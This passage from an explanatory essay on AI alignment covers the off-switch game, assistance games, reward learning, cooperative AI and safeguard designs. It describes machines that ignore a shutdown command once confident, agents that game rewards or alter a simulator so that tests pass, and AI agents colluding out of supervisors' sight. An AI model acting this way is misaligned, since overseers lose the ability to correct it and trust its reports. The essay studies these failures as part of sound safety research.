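
- If the robot acts immediately, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- If it defers to a human who never makes a mistake, the human allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. The expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot should therefore leave its off switch working. It doesn't need a special rule to do this, because this human's decision to switch it off is evidence that the action was bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

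The example also shows why Russell thinks uncertainty about objectives is different from ordinary ignorance. A machine that can never learn more about its objective may as well replace the uncertain value with its average, which is 2, and act on that. Standard methods did this for decades. But the average is the wrong value to use if somebody can supply more information, which in this example is worth 4 points.

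The robot also has to treat the human's decision as related to the value of the action. If it thinks the switch is triggered at random, it gains nothing by waiting. If the human decides by tossing a coin, for example, deferring is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the robot does better by acting, which is worth 2.

### What happens as the machine grows confident

Real people make mistakes, so suppose that the human makes the wrong decision at a rate of e, whether the action is good or bad. The human then allows a good action with a probability of 1 − e and a bad one with a probability of e. Deferring is worth

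0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

which is more than 2 only while e is below 0.4. If the robot becomes more confident that its action is good, the limit falls.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Robot defers if the error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 − 10e | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 8 − 10e | 0.2 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 − 10e | 0.05 |
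| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10e | 0.01 |

In this example, the robot defers as long as it expects the human to be wrong less often than it would be by acting alone, so the limit on the human's error rate is always the probability that the action is bad. This leads to the main objection to Russell's proposal. As a machine learns about human preferences, it will become more confident about them, and a lower rate of human error will be enough to make it ignore the off switch. It is therefore likely to defer less just as it becomes more capable than the people supervising it.

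Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the robot is certain of the human's preferences, deferring is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot that is too uncertain will keep asking and be of little use. The basic game has no penalty for asking, but in practice asking takes up people's time. At a probability of 0.95, even a faultless human adds only 0.5 points, so a robot that took that time into account might stop asking quite early.

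The table pessimistically assumes that people err equally often whatever the stakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead use a model in which people mostly make mistakes about things that matter little. In their formula, the probability that a human allows an action worth U is 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable human. With β at 5, someone would allow an action worth −10 about 12% of the time, but an action worth −50 only about 0.005% of the time. Under this model, deference is much safer when the stakes are high. But that depends on the human recognizing a terrible plan, and a very capable machine might propose plans whose consequences nobody can judge.

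Ryan Carey raised a more serious problem in 2018. He built scenarios showing that a programmer's error in a robot's model of human preferences can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. Suppose a good action is worth 10, a bad one -10, and shutting down 0. The robot is considering an action with a 0.6 chance of being good, but its faulty model puts the chance at 0.95. The human decides wrongly 10% of the time. The robot calculates that acting is worth 9 and deferring to the human is worth 8.5, so it acts. With the correct probability, acting is worth 2 and deferring is worth 5. The faulty model therefore leads the robot to ignore the off switch when people need it most. Carey concluded that shutdown should depend on as little as possible working correctly, such as one small module that engineers have verified. In the assistance game, it depends on all of the robot's beliefs about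 what people want.

One reply from Russell's side is that a machine shouldn't always defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where a big red off switch would be irresponsible. They also point out that an order to stop is useful even to a robot that knows the human's preferences exactly, because the human may know something about the world that the robot doesn't. In a 2017 paper, Smitha Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell examine how a robot might detect that its model of a person is wrong, and suggest that robots should err on the side of obedience.

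The toddler example works because everyone can see that the car's judgment is better than the toddler's. It doesn't help people decide whether to trust a machine that is confident and possibly wrong, which is Carey's case. A detector for faulty models would help only if it worked on errors that its designers didn't think of. Russell claims that such machines benefit people if their initial beliefs meet certain assumptions. Somebody has to choose those beliefs, and choosing them well involves some of the same difficulty as writing a correct objective. The approach is probably still an improvement, since a machine with broad initial beliefs can correct many mistakes by watching people. In *If We Succeed*, Russell writes that an uncertain robot will in general defer to human control, but he doesn't mention there that this depends on how often the human errs.

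Russell discusses human error as an obstacle to learning preferences. A machine that assumed people were perfectly rational might infer that someone who made a losing move in chess wanted to lose. To avoid this mistake, the machine needs a model of how people actually think, including their limited ability to calculate, but nobody has a complete one.

### Whether anyone chose the standard model

Some AI researchers object that Russell is attacking a position nobody holds. Nobody decided that people should write down a complete objective with certainty, and few researchers defend the idea when he criticizes it. Their algorithms need some specification of the goal because that is how researchers set up a problem. This applies to search and logic as well as reinforcement learning. The main exception is research on human-robot interaction, where the difficulty of stating goals is hard to avoid.

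This is a fair correction to the history. It is misleading to describe the standard model as a doctrine that a generation of researchers adopted and now has to give up. But Russell's argument doesn't depend on anyone having believed in the model. If nearly every algorithm treats its objective as known, engineers who use those algorithms will build machines that treat their objectives as known, whatever their philosophical views.

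A better version of the objection is that engineers revise objectives in practice. They watch what the system does, notice that the vacuum cleaner is dumping dirt, and change the reward. The algorithm treats its objective as fixed, but developers keep changing it as they learn more about what people want. This may explain why the standard model has worked so well for so long. But the defence holds only while people can spot problems and correct them before they do serious harm, and Russell is mainly worried about machines for which people can do neither.

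### A larger assistance game

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only in small settings such as the paperclip example. In 2025 Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, including Russell and Dragan, published AssistanceZero, a method for much larger ones. They tested it in a version of the video game Minecraft in which a person builds a structure out of blocks and an assistant helps without being told what the structure is. The game has more than 10^400 possible goals, so the assistant can't store a probability for each one.

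AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for board games, which uses a neural network to guide its search through possible moves. AlphaZero is given the rules and what counts as winning, but the assistant isn't given the person's goal, so Laidlaw and colleagues added predictions of the person's next actions and of the rewards. These let the assistant plan while it is still unclear what the person is building. For instance, it might lay a floor that nearly every likely house would need, and wait for more evidence before starting on the roof.

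The method outperformed both imitation learning and reinforcement learning without planning. In a study with human participants, people needed significantly fewer actions to finish their buildings when the assistant helped. These results answer the complaint that assistance games are too hard to compute for anything beyond toy examples. They are weaker evidence about safety, because the goal was a fixed arrangement of blocks and the assistant couldn't do anything dangerous or resist being switched off. People's preferences about a real house also include the cost, the neighbours and things the owner hasn't thought of yet.

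AssistanceZero is also quite different from the language models that most people use as AI assistants. In 2022 Russell thought it likely that within a decade the field would move back towards systems built from explicit logic and probability. Such a system suits an assistance game because it can store a probability for each hypothesis about what someone wants. The leading systems are still large neural networks, and nobody can directly look up the probabilities they assign to a user's possible goals.

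### Human feedback and checkable rewards

AI companies nevertheless use training methods that partly resemble Russell's proposal. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of answers from a model and say which they prefer. Engineers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices, and train the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

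This fits his third principle well, because the information about preferences comes from human behaviour, but it fits the second badly. Once the reward model is finished, training treats its score as the true objective and rewards the language model for raising it, even where the reward model is wrong. Russell says the main difference between the old and new models is whether the machine keeps getting information about preferences from people while it is running. By that test, the training stage mostly fits the old definition.

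A finished chatbot is harder to classify. It often asks what a user means and changes course when the user objects, as a player in an assistance game would. But it may do this because raters liked such answers during training, rather than because it tracks its uncertainty about the user's goals. Its behaviour in ordinary conversations would be the same either way, but could differ in unusual situations, such as when it could please the user by hiding a mistake.

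Many recent models also learn from rewards that a program can check. A model earns a reward if its mathematical answer is correct or its code passes a set of tests, without a person judging the result. This is nearly the pure form of the standard model. Cases where the check captures everything people want don't weaken Russell's argument. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, give the example of a precisely stated theorem and a sound proof checker, where any proof that passes is valid. They contrast this with code that passes every supplied test and runs very fast, but has a subtle bug that shows up only on an untested input. Most of what people want from an assistant is closer to the code example, because a check can miss part of it.

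### Evidence that fixed objectives go wrong

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases, 16 of them newly documented, in which AI systems surprised the researchers who built or studied them. Some of the surprises were welcome discoveries. In other cases, systems did what their task literally specified but missed its purpose, or broke constraints that their developers thought were unbreakable. One system sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside a video game to create a false appearance of success. The paper mostly leaves out tests staged to provoke bad behaviour, so these are largely problems that people ran into while working on something else.

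Dharna and colleagues conclude that training on huge amounts of internet data hasn't solved the problem, and that more capable models can make it worse. A curated collection can show that such failures still happen in many areas of the field, but not how common they are, because nobody submits anecdotes about systems that worked as intended. None of the examples described here was a catastrophe, so the claim that such failures could lead to disaster needs a separate argument.

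In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study objectives that score a machine only on outcomes, regardless of how it brought them about. In one example, a coding agent maintains the software of an electricity grid and is scored on the number of power cuts and the results of simulated tests. Most power cuts happen because a safety system shuts equipment down when a sensor reading gets too high, so the agent raises the safety limits. It then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. The number of power cuts falls, but the risk of a huge blackout grows.

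The danger in this example comes from competence. An agent that took random actions would have trouble getting a single change to the software accepted, and a humanoid robot with an untrained neural network would fall over and lie there harmlessly. But a superintelligent robot that pursued an arbitrary objective could rearrange the world to achieve that objective.

Marklund and colleagues then ask how much information about people's true preferences an objective must contain to be safe in the hands of such an agent. In their simplest case, every outcome is either safe or unsafe, and the amount of information I satisfies

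$$I \geq \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}} \times D(V \,\|\, p_{\text{safe}})$$

Here p_safe is the proportion of outcomes that are safe, and V is how often the designer wants the result to be safe. D is a standard measure of the distance between two probabilities, and it grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The term p_att is the chance that the agent could bring about any particular outcome if it tried. If that chance is one in a million, describing a single safe outcome is almost useless because the agent probably can't reach it, so the designer needs to list about a million safe outcomes.

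The result depends heavily on the numbers. Suppose that one outcome in a thousand is safe, that p_att is one in a million, and that the designer wants a safe result at least half the time. D is then about 4 bits, so the formula requires about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. That is much less than companies already use to train reward models. Marklund and colleagues suggest a far larger figure for the coding agent: terabytes for each of millions or billions of outcomes. This would be prohibitive, but it assumes that safe outcomes are so rare that identifying one takes about as much information as describing it in full. They argue informally for the size of these quantities and don't measure them in a real system.

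Their basic theorem also assumes that a machine can't infer the value of one outcome from the value of another. A machine that had learned that a blackout in Madrid was bad could not infer that a blackout in Lisbon would be bad too. They acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version, in which the machine generalizes perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between them. In their example, the number of alternatives needed stays about the same, because similar outcomes tend to be reachable or unreachable together. But people's preferences are much more connected than the second version assumes, and a model trained on most of the internet has plenty of evidence of how.

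The paper covers objectives learned from human feedback as well as ones that programmers write by hand, so its argument is broader than the complaint that programmers overlook things. Marklund and colleagues suggest two approaches. The first is to limit capability, for example by keeping a trained model close to the model it started from. They prove that some amount of restraint can produce better results than doing nothing, even if the objective contains very little information, but the proof doesn't specify how much restraint to use. The second is to keep updating the objective while the machine works, through feedback and questions. This is close to what Russell proposes, and he commented on the paper. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether updating the objective this way would prevent a catastrophe.

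### Alignment as a problem of generalization

In an October 2026 paper, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua start from the same gap between what people want and what a machine optimizes. They think learning theory can address much of this gap. Learning theory already studies when success on training examples carries over to new examples. They extend the question to requirements, asking when a system that meets the requirements it was trained on will also meet ones it has never encountered.

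Each requirement consists of a way of scoring errors, a range of situations in which to apply it, and a threshold for what is acceptable. The aim is to minimize the probability that the system violates a requirement drawn at random. The main example is a self-driving car that learns by imitating human drivers. Suppose, to use an invented number, that a hazard appears in one scene out of 10,000.

| | Average error in ordinary scenes | Average error in hazards | Average over all scenes |
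|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.1001 |
| Model B | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.1100 |
| Acceptable limit | 0.15 | 0.20 | |

Model A scores higher on a single average, even though it is terrible at avoiding hazards. If ordinary scenes and hazards have separate requirements, Model B meets both, while Model A fails the hazard requirement, which is the one that matters. Once a model meets the requirement for ordinary scenes, imitating people more closely in those scenes does not improve its evaluation.

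Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also calculate how much testing is needed. Suppose engineers want to catch any system that breaks more than 5% of requirements by a margin of over 0.1, on a scale where errors range from 0 to 1. By their formula, it is enough to draw 120 new requirements and test each on 35 new examples, for a total of only 4,200 examples. A system that bad would have less than a 5% chance of passing every test. These numbers hold however complicated the system is.

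The approach doesn't follow Russell's advice. Only the engineers, not the machine, are uncertain whether they have captured what people want, and the machine doesn't have to learn about preferences after training. If it works, people could keep the standard model and specify objectives much better than they do now. This would contradict Russell's claim that the standard model is unworkable, at least for systems whose requirements people can list and test.

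The guarantee has important limits for very capable machines. It applies only to requirements drawn from the same collection as the tests, and someone has to build that collection. If nobody thought to include a requirement about tampering with the simulator, a machine could pass all 120 tests and still tamper with it. A 5% failure rate is also more serious for a powerful optimizer than for a cow detector, whose failures are scattered, because an agent that gains something by breaking a particular requirement may break it at every opportunity.

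Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say that their framework doesn't fully solve alignment. Their main open question is how many requirements a system must learn from before it will satisfy ones it hasn't seen. The dispute with Marklund and colleagues is over much the same question. Designers would have to specify an impossible amount in advance if knowing what people want in one situation does little to predict what they want in another. But if a system can learn the rest from a modest number of requirements, designers may not need to build uncertainty about the objective into it.

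## The call to treat intelligence as social

Russell's assistance games mostly involve one person and one machine. When many people have machines working for them, each machine can serve its own user faithfully and the outcome can still be worse for everyone. In *Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground*, a 2021 commentary in *Nature*, Allan Dafoe, Yoram Bachrach, Gillian Hadfield, Eric Horvitz, Kate Larson and Thore Graepel argued that AI needed a new science to deal with such problems. According to the University of Waterloo's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021), they expected AI systems that engage poorly with people to deliver less than promised, and possibly to seriously damage personal and social relationships. They also thought cooperative intelligence was unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research. This is hard to reconcile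 with *Reward is enough*, which predicted that social abilities would come with reward maximization in a rich enough environment.

The longer version of the argument, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), had appeared a few months earlier. It defines the field as AI research that helps individuals, whether people or machines, find ways to improve their joint welfare. In the Alignment Newsletter, the DeepMind researcher Rohin Shah divides the subject into cooperation between AI systems, between AI systems and people, and among people with the help of AI. Machine translation is an example of the last, because it lets people who speak different languages work together.

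### Too much chess

Dafoe and colleagues complain that most of the famous results with several agents come from games such as backgammon, chess, Go, two-player poker and StarCraft. These games are zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss, so the players have nothing to gain by cooperating. Researchers had good reasons to start with them. In a two-player zero-sum game, each side has a strategy that guarantees it a certain result whatever the opponent does, and there are efficient methods for computing that strategy.

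But most situations aren't pure conflict. If two players have two options each and rank the four possible outcomes, there are 144 distinct games, and the players share some interests in the overwhelming majority of them. Adding a third player usually makes pure conflict impossible, since two of the three can gain by working together, if only against the other one. Dafoe and colleagues also found that around 10–15% of the citations to multi-agent work in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers and 4% in other multi-agent papers.

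This evidence is rather indirect. Counting possible games reveals little about how often each kind comes up in life, and the citation analysis judged each paper's topic roughly, from keywords such as "chess". Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that researchers were already turning to cooperative games such as Hanabi, a card game in which everyone wins or loses together. They wanted more work on *mixed-motive* games, in which the players' interests partly coincide and partly conflict. Trust, deception and broken promises matter most in these games.

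### Four abilities

Dafoe and colleagues list four things that help agents cooperate: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. They illustrate each with a small game.

*Understanding* means being able to predict what others will do, often by knowing what they want. Suppose Ana will work on either of two research topics as long as Ben joins her, while Ben prefers the first topic whatever she does. Ana's payoff is 1 if they choose the same topic, 0 if she is alone on the second, and −0.1 if she is alone on the first. If she doesn't know Ben's preference, she should choose the first topic only if she thinks there is more than a 52% chance that he will. If she knows his preference, she can choose the first topic with confidence, and both are better off.

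Sometimes the players know each other's preferences and still need *communication*. Suppose two hunters get 1 each if they hunt a stag together. A hunter who hunts a stag alone loses 1.2, and one who hunts hares gets 0 whatever the other does. Each hunter should go for the stag only if the other is more than about 55% likely to do the same, so two nervous hunters may both settle for hares. Saying "stag" should be enough for one hunter to persuade the other to join the stag hunt. A hunter who intends to catch hares gains nothing by lying about it, so the other has good reason to believe the message.

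Talking works less well when the players want different outcomes. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. They get 1 each if both swerve and 0 each if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0.5 and the other gets 1.5. Either driver can announce that they will go straight, but the other can pretend not to have heard. *Commitment* solves this problem. If one driver visibly can't turn the wheel, the other does best to swerve, and there is no crash. The committed driver gets three times as much as the one who swerved.

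*Institutions* are the rules, norms and organizations that shape how people deal with one another. Dafoe and colleagues illustrate them with the Prisoner's Dilemma, which also shows most clearly how a commitment can help both sides. Suppose two companies run self-driving cars that can warn each other about debris on the road. Sending warnings lowers a company's payoff by 0.5, and receiving them raises it by 1.5. This example is invented, but its payoffs match those of the version in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. Company A's payoff comes first.

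| | B shares | B withholds | B is bound to share if A shares, and only then |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |
| **A withholds** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without a commitment, A and B each gain 0.5 by withholding their warnings, whatever the other does. If each company's software chooses its best reply, both withhold and get 0, although both would get 1 by sharing. Better information wouldn't help, since each side already knows everything about the game. By the standard definition of intelligence, neither company's software has made a mistake.

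In the last column, B can bind itself to do whatever A does, for instance through a system that releases the two companies' warnings only together. A then gets 1 if it shares and 0 if it withholds, so it shares. B's commitment must depend on what A does, because if B simply bound itself to share, A would withhold and get 1.5, leaving B with −0.5.

Companies can rarely make such a commitment by themselves. They may need a court that enforces contracts, or a trusted third party that handles the exchange. Repeated dealings can also sustain cooperation, without a central authority. Suppose that after each round there is an 80% chance of another, which makes five rounds on average. B follows tit-for-tat, so it shares at first and then copies A's previous move. A can expect a total of 5 if it always shares, but only 1.5 if it always withholds.

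### Tests with unfamiliar partners

An agent that has always trained with the same partners may have learned their habits but very little about cooperation. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, built more than 80 tests to tell whether an agent has learned to cooperate or only learned its partners' habits. A developer can train agents in a simulated environment for as long as they like. The test then puts those agents into the same environment with strangers, which Leibo and colleagues trained separately and kept hidden. As *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) explains, the agents already know the physical surroundings, so the test isolates how well they cope with new social situations.

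In Clean Up, one of the environments, players earn rewards by picking berries, but the berries grow poorly if the river gets too dirty, and nobody earns anything directly by cleaning it. In some scenarios, the agents under test are the majority and have to cope with a few unfamiliar agents. In others they are the minority, and may need to work out the local conventions and follow them. Other scenarios fill every place with copies of a single agent to test what would happen if everyone behaved as it does. If that agent only picked berries, for example, the population would soon run short of them.

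The tests exposed weaknesses that were not apparent from the agents' performance in training. Leibo and colleagues also found that training agents to maximize the group's total reward often made them less robust in new social situations than training each agent to maximize its own. This may be because agents that have only met selfless partners never learn to deal with selfish ones. The result suggests that a generous objective is not enough to make an agent a good cooperator.

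The main score is the average reward of the agents under test, excluding the strangers' rewards. Agents that cooperated well among themselves and exploited the strangers could therefore score very well. Leibo and colleagues suggest also measuring the strangers' rewards, as a sign of how the agents might affect people.

### Language models in social dilemmas

Melting Pot tests agents trained by reinforcement learning, a method the *Nature* commentary also favoured. Shah wasn't sure this was the best method and suggested that it might be better to train a large language model on text first, then use human judgments to make it cooperative. Much of the research has since moved to language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest at the 2024 NeurIPS machine learning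 conference that tested how well agents built from these models handled unfamiliar mixed-motive situations.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent numbers. It tested six set-ups: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models played four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a game about contributing to a public good. In a single round, with nothing added to help them cooperate, all the newer models consistently chose the selfish action, usually every time. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in three of the four games. The newer models that didn't reason were selfish too, although studies from 2025 had blamed this kind of behaviour on training models to reason at length.

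Tewolde and colleagues then added arrangements of the kind that Dafoe and colleagues would call institutions:

- *Repetition:* the same players meet again and remember the last three rounds.
- *Reputation:* players change partners every round and can look up a new partner's past moves. A fuller version also shows how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- *Mediation:* players can hand their decision to a mediator, whose plan they all know in advance.
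- *Contracts:* players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

For contracts and mediation, every model proposed a design and the players voted on which to use. In the example of the two car companies, a contract could require a company that withholds its warnings to pay 1 to one that shares. Sharing would then bring a company 0.5 more than withholding, whether the other company shares (1 rather than 0.5) or withholds (0.5 rather than 0).

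The table shows how far each arrangement moved the players from the result when everyone is selfish (0%) toward the result when everyone cooperates (100%). The right-hand column shows the results of a simulation in which more successful models gradually became more common.

| Arrangement | Equal mix of models | After the successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, fuller version | 23% | not calculated |
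| Reputation, simple version | 32% | not calculated |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

In theory, all of these arrangements can support full cooperation among selfish players, though it is also stable for no one to cooperate. The differences therefore come from how the models used them. Reputation worked badly because the models hardly ever rewarded good behaviour towards others. They even cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. The gap between the two versions of reputation doesn't mean much, since it is smaller than the uncertainty in either figure.

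Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximize its own points, so a model that withheld cooperation in a single round was correctly following its instructions. The results therefore don't show that language models are selfish by nature. GPT-4o seemed generous partly because it was confused. In some cases it recognized the best action but chose at random to stay unpredictable. The experiment tests whether competent, self-interested agents can reach a better outcome when the rules allow it. With contracts or mediation, they mostly can, but the gains varied by model. On the same scale, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 114% under contracts, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 56% and GPT-4o 45%.

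### Cooperation against outsiders

Two companies that exchange warnings about debris help their passengers and harm nobody. But suppose the players are two shops and "sharing" means keeping prices high. With the same payoffs, the same commitment would let both shops get 1 instead of 0, while their customers would pay more. The table can't show this harm because the customers aren't players.

Dafoe and colleagues raise this objection to their own proposal. They cite research suggesting that pricing software may increase the risk of collusion between firms even without explicit communication, and point out that criminals use reputation systems too. Cooperative skills can also help an agent coerce others. An agent that understands what others want can find their weaknesses, and one that can make credible promises can also make credible threats. The driver in Chicken who can't turn the wheel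 is close to making a threat. It may be hard to train cooperation without also training coercion, since cooperation often depends on punishing those who break the rules.

The traveller's dilemma, one of the games in CoopEval, illustrates the difficulty. Two players each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, both players receive that amount. Otherwise, both receive the lower price, plus $2 for the player who named it and minus $2 for the other. Both would get $5 by naming $5, but each does better by undercutting the other, until they end up at $2. The benchmark counts $5 as full cooperation, but if the players were competing shops, most people would call that price-fixing and prefer the undercutting.

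Dafoe and colleagues hypothesize in reply that large improvements in cooperative skill are good on balance if they are widely shared, and they give three arguments for this.

- Cooperation by definition benefits those who take part, and harm to outsiders is a secondary effect, which they expect to be smaller in most cases.
- Improvements in coercion tend to cancel out when everyone has them, just as two chess players who both train will remain about equally matched. Improvements in cooperation add up.
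- In both evolution and human history, large cooperative groups seem to have done better than small parasitic ones.

The hypothesis depends largely on everyone improving together. If one company's agents become much better at bargaining before anyone else's do, their advantage isn't cancelled out. The historical argument is also less reassuring than it sounds, because a large group's success is little evidence of how it treated the people it displaced. Dafoe and colleagues offer the hypothesis only as a starting point and call for research into when it holds.

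They also suggest prioritizing skills that help cooperation more than coercion. For example, a contract that needs everyone's consent may be safer than a commitment one side can make alone. Requiring consent would protect the second driver in Chicken, who would never agree to be the only one to swerve if a better deal were available. It would not help the shops' customers, though, because both shops consent to the high prices.

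Collusion among AI agents could also exclude the people who are supposed to supervise them. For example, many agents working for one company might agree on a plan that no person had approved. Even if cooperation benefits those who take part, the supervisors would not be taking part. The outcome for them would depend on whether the agents count people's interests as well as their own, and agents can be skilled at cooperating without doing so.

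### A new definition or a new field?

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* mostly calls for a new research area. Dafoe and colleagues say that AI research has focused on the intelligence of individual agents and the time is right to work on social intelligence as well. They describe cooperative AI as a bet on which conversations between researchers will be productive. A researcher could accept all of this and keep Legg and Hutter's definition, since its "wide range of environments" can include ones with other agents.

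More radically, the same paper defines social intelligence as the ability of groups to cooperate in solving their problems. On this view, intelligence can belong to a group, and two excellent agents can form a stupid pair. The companies that withhold their warnings are an example. Melting Pot partly measures this by scoring populations of agents and testing what happens when everyone behaves alike. Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2023), two of whom also worked on Melting Pot, go further and argue that "understanding intelligence demands a multi-agent context". They base this on evidence that natural intelligence emerged in networks of interacting agents. Intelligence may have arisen that way, but it doesn't follow that a definition has to mention other agents, since a person alone on an island can still be intelligent.

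Holtman lists the *Nature* commentary among the calls motivated by alignment, but it is also motivated by capability. It calls for AI that fits human intentions and values, and warns that socially inept systems could do damage and will be less useful. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* places alignment largely outside its scope because it takes each agent's preferences as given. Dafoe and colleagues call alignment a "vertical" problem between a person and their machine, and cooperation a "horizontal" one between people who want different things.

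Whether the horizontal problem counts as alignment depends on whose wishes an aligned machine has to follow. If it only has to do what its own user wants, both car companies have aligned machines but still get a bad result. If it has to act as everyone affected would want, solving the vertical problem for each user separately isn't enough. Shah connects the two problems in another way, expecting an AI system that is better at cooperating with people in particular to be easier to align with its user.

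The evidence is mixed so far on the prediction that cooperative intelligence won't emerge by itself. The general-purpose models in CoopEval used contracts and mediators well and could explain why, mostly in terms of self-interest. That supports Silver and colleagues' view more than Dafoe's, although the models' training data may have included a great deal about the Prisoner's Dilemma. But the models were poor at rewarding a good reputation, and they didn't invent the institutions that helped them, which Tewolde and colleagues had to provide.

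## Keeping reward maximization and adding safeguards

The language models that Tewolde and colleagues tested kept maximizing their own points, but they mostly cooperated once they could make contracts. Some researchers want to make individual machines safer in a similar way, by keeping reward maximization and adding parts that limit its harm. They keep the working definition of intelligence and extend it.

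### Five problems for a cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists five research problems about accidents, meaning unintended, harmful behaviour that results from poor design. Much of the public discussion at the time was about superintelligent machines with the wrong goals. Amodei and colleagues thought this focus led to imprecise speculation, and that researchers could already study the underlying problems by experiment. Their main example is an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

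- *Negative side effects:* the robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- *Reward hacking:* the robot earns a reward when it sees no mess, so it disables its own vision.
- *Scalable oversight:* the robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a stray phone, and it can't ask everyone in the office about every object.
- *Safe exploration:* the robot should try out different ways of mopping, but never by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
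- *Distributional shift:* cleaning methods that the robot learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory.

If a robot breaks vases or disables its own vision, its designer has written the wrong objective. Oversight can be a problem even when the designer knows the right objective, because checking the robot's work against it may take too much of people's time. A robot with a perfect objective can still do damage while it experiments, or because its training didn't cover the place where it now works.

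The side effects of a robot working in an office are hard to prevent because the office contains too many fragile things to list. A designer could penalize every change from the starting state, but then the robot would also try to stop other people from changing anything. The designer could avoid this by penalizing only differences from what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box isn't safe. The designer could also penalize the robot's influence, measured by how precisely it can control what happens. By that measure, a button that cuts the power to a million homes gives the robot only one bit of influence, because the robot can only press it or leave it alone.

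These remedies leave the basic design unchanged, since people still supply an objective and the machine still maximizes it. Amodei and colleagues mention Russell's assistance game, but only as one of several ways to avoid side effects, and they say practical systems of that kind are a long way off. This is why Holtman sees no call for a shift in foundations here. He adds that machine learning researchers can work on many of these problems within their usual area of work, and that many are keen to do so.

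The list did affect how some researchers judged success. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned several of the problems into small simulated tasks, some of which score the agent on a measure it can't see. Two standard learning agents became good at collecting the visible reward but failed the tasks in which that reward didn't match what the designer wanted. This was expected, since the agents weren't built to handle the difference. But under this kind of scoring, an agent can maximize its reward perfectly and still fail, which is impossible under Legg and Hutter's definition.

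Amodei and colleagues also sketched two remedies for reward hacking that are closer to Holtman's later proposals. *Adversarial blinding* would train an agent so that it can't understand some part of its environment, such as how its reward is generated. *Variable indifference* would let an agent know about a variable but give it no reason to influence that variable, so that it would, for example, maximize its reward without trying to change the reward function or manipulate people.

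### A filter for illegal actions

Holtman wrote *Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures* for everyone in the alignment debate and explicitly not for AI researchers. He wants people who aren't specialists to know what they can demand of designers, given the technology that already exists. A cognitive architecture, in his sense, is the set of connected parts with which a person, company, government or machine takes in information and decides what to do. A law-abiding company's architecture includes compliance officers, who can block a plan however profitable it is. Holtman proposes the same arrangement for an AI:

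1. One part of the system lists the possible actions, such as the advertisements it could show to a user.
2. A filter removes the illegal ones, which may include gambling advertisements if the user is a minor.
3. Another part estimates the profit from each remaining action.
4. The system takes the most profitable one.

The filter removes illegal actions from consideration, so the AI can't choose them however profitable they are. If breaking the law only lowered an action's score, a large enough profit could outweigh the penalty.

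Holtman suggests that the filter be an expert system, a program of hand-written rules like MYCIN. Programmers would go through the relevant laws with the company's legal department and turn them into rules. He says companies routinely use such designs. But he expects a machine learning researcher to propose a project to get neural networks to translate the law automatically, and meeting a reasonable demand would then have to wait for a research result.

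Such a filter has the weakness that Brooks saw in MYCIN, because it can only apply its rules to the facts it receives. If the system has no record that a user is 15, the gambling advertisement gets through. Maximizing profit makes such gaps more serious. Suppose 100 of the system's 1,000 possible actions are illegal and more profitable than any legal one, and the filter catches 99 of those 100. The system will choose the one that the filter missed, so in this case a filter that is 99% effective doesn't prevent illegal behaviour. The design is therefore best suited to cases where the law is clear and the system can check the facts.

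### When a fine becomes a price

In Holtman's main example, a company uses an AI to deal with customers through a website and maximize profits. Customers who feel mistreated may complain to a regulator, who may fine the company. An AI that models this accurately will learn which customers are likely to complain, and may treat only those customers properly. The AI treats the fine as a business cost, although the regulator meant it as a signal to stop mistreating people.

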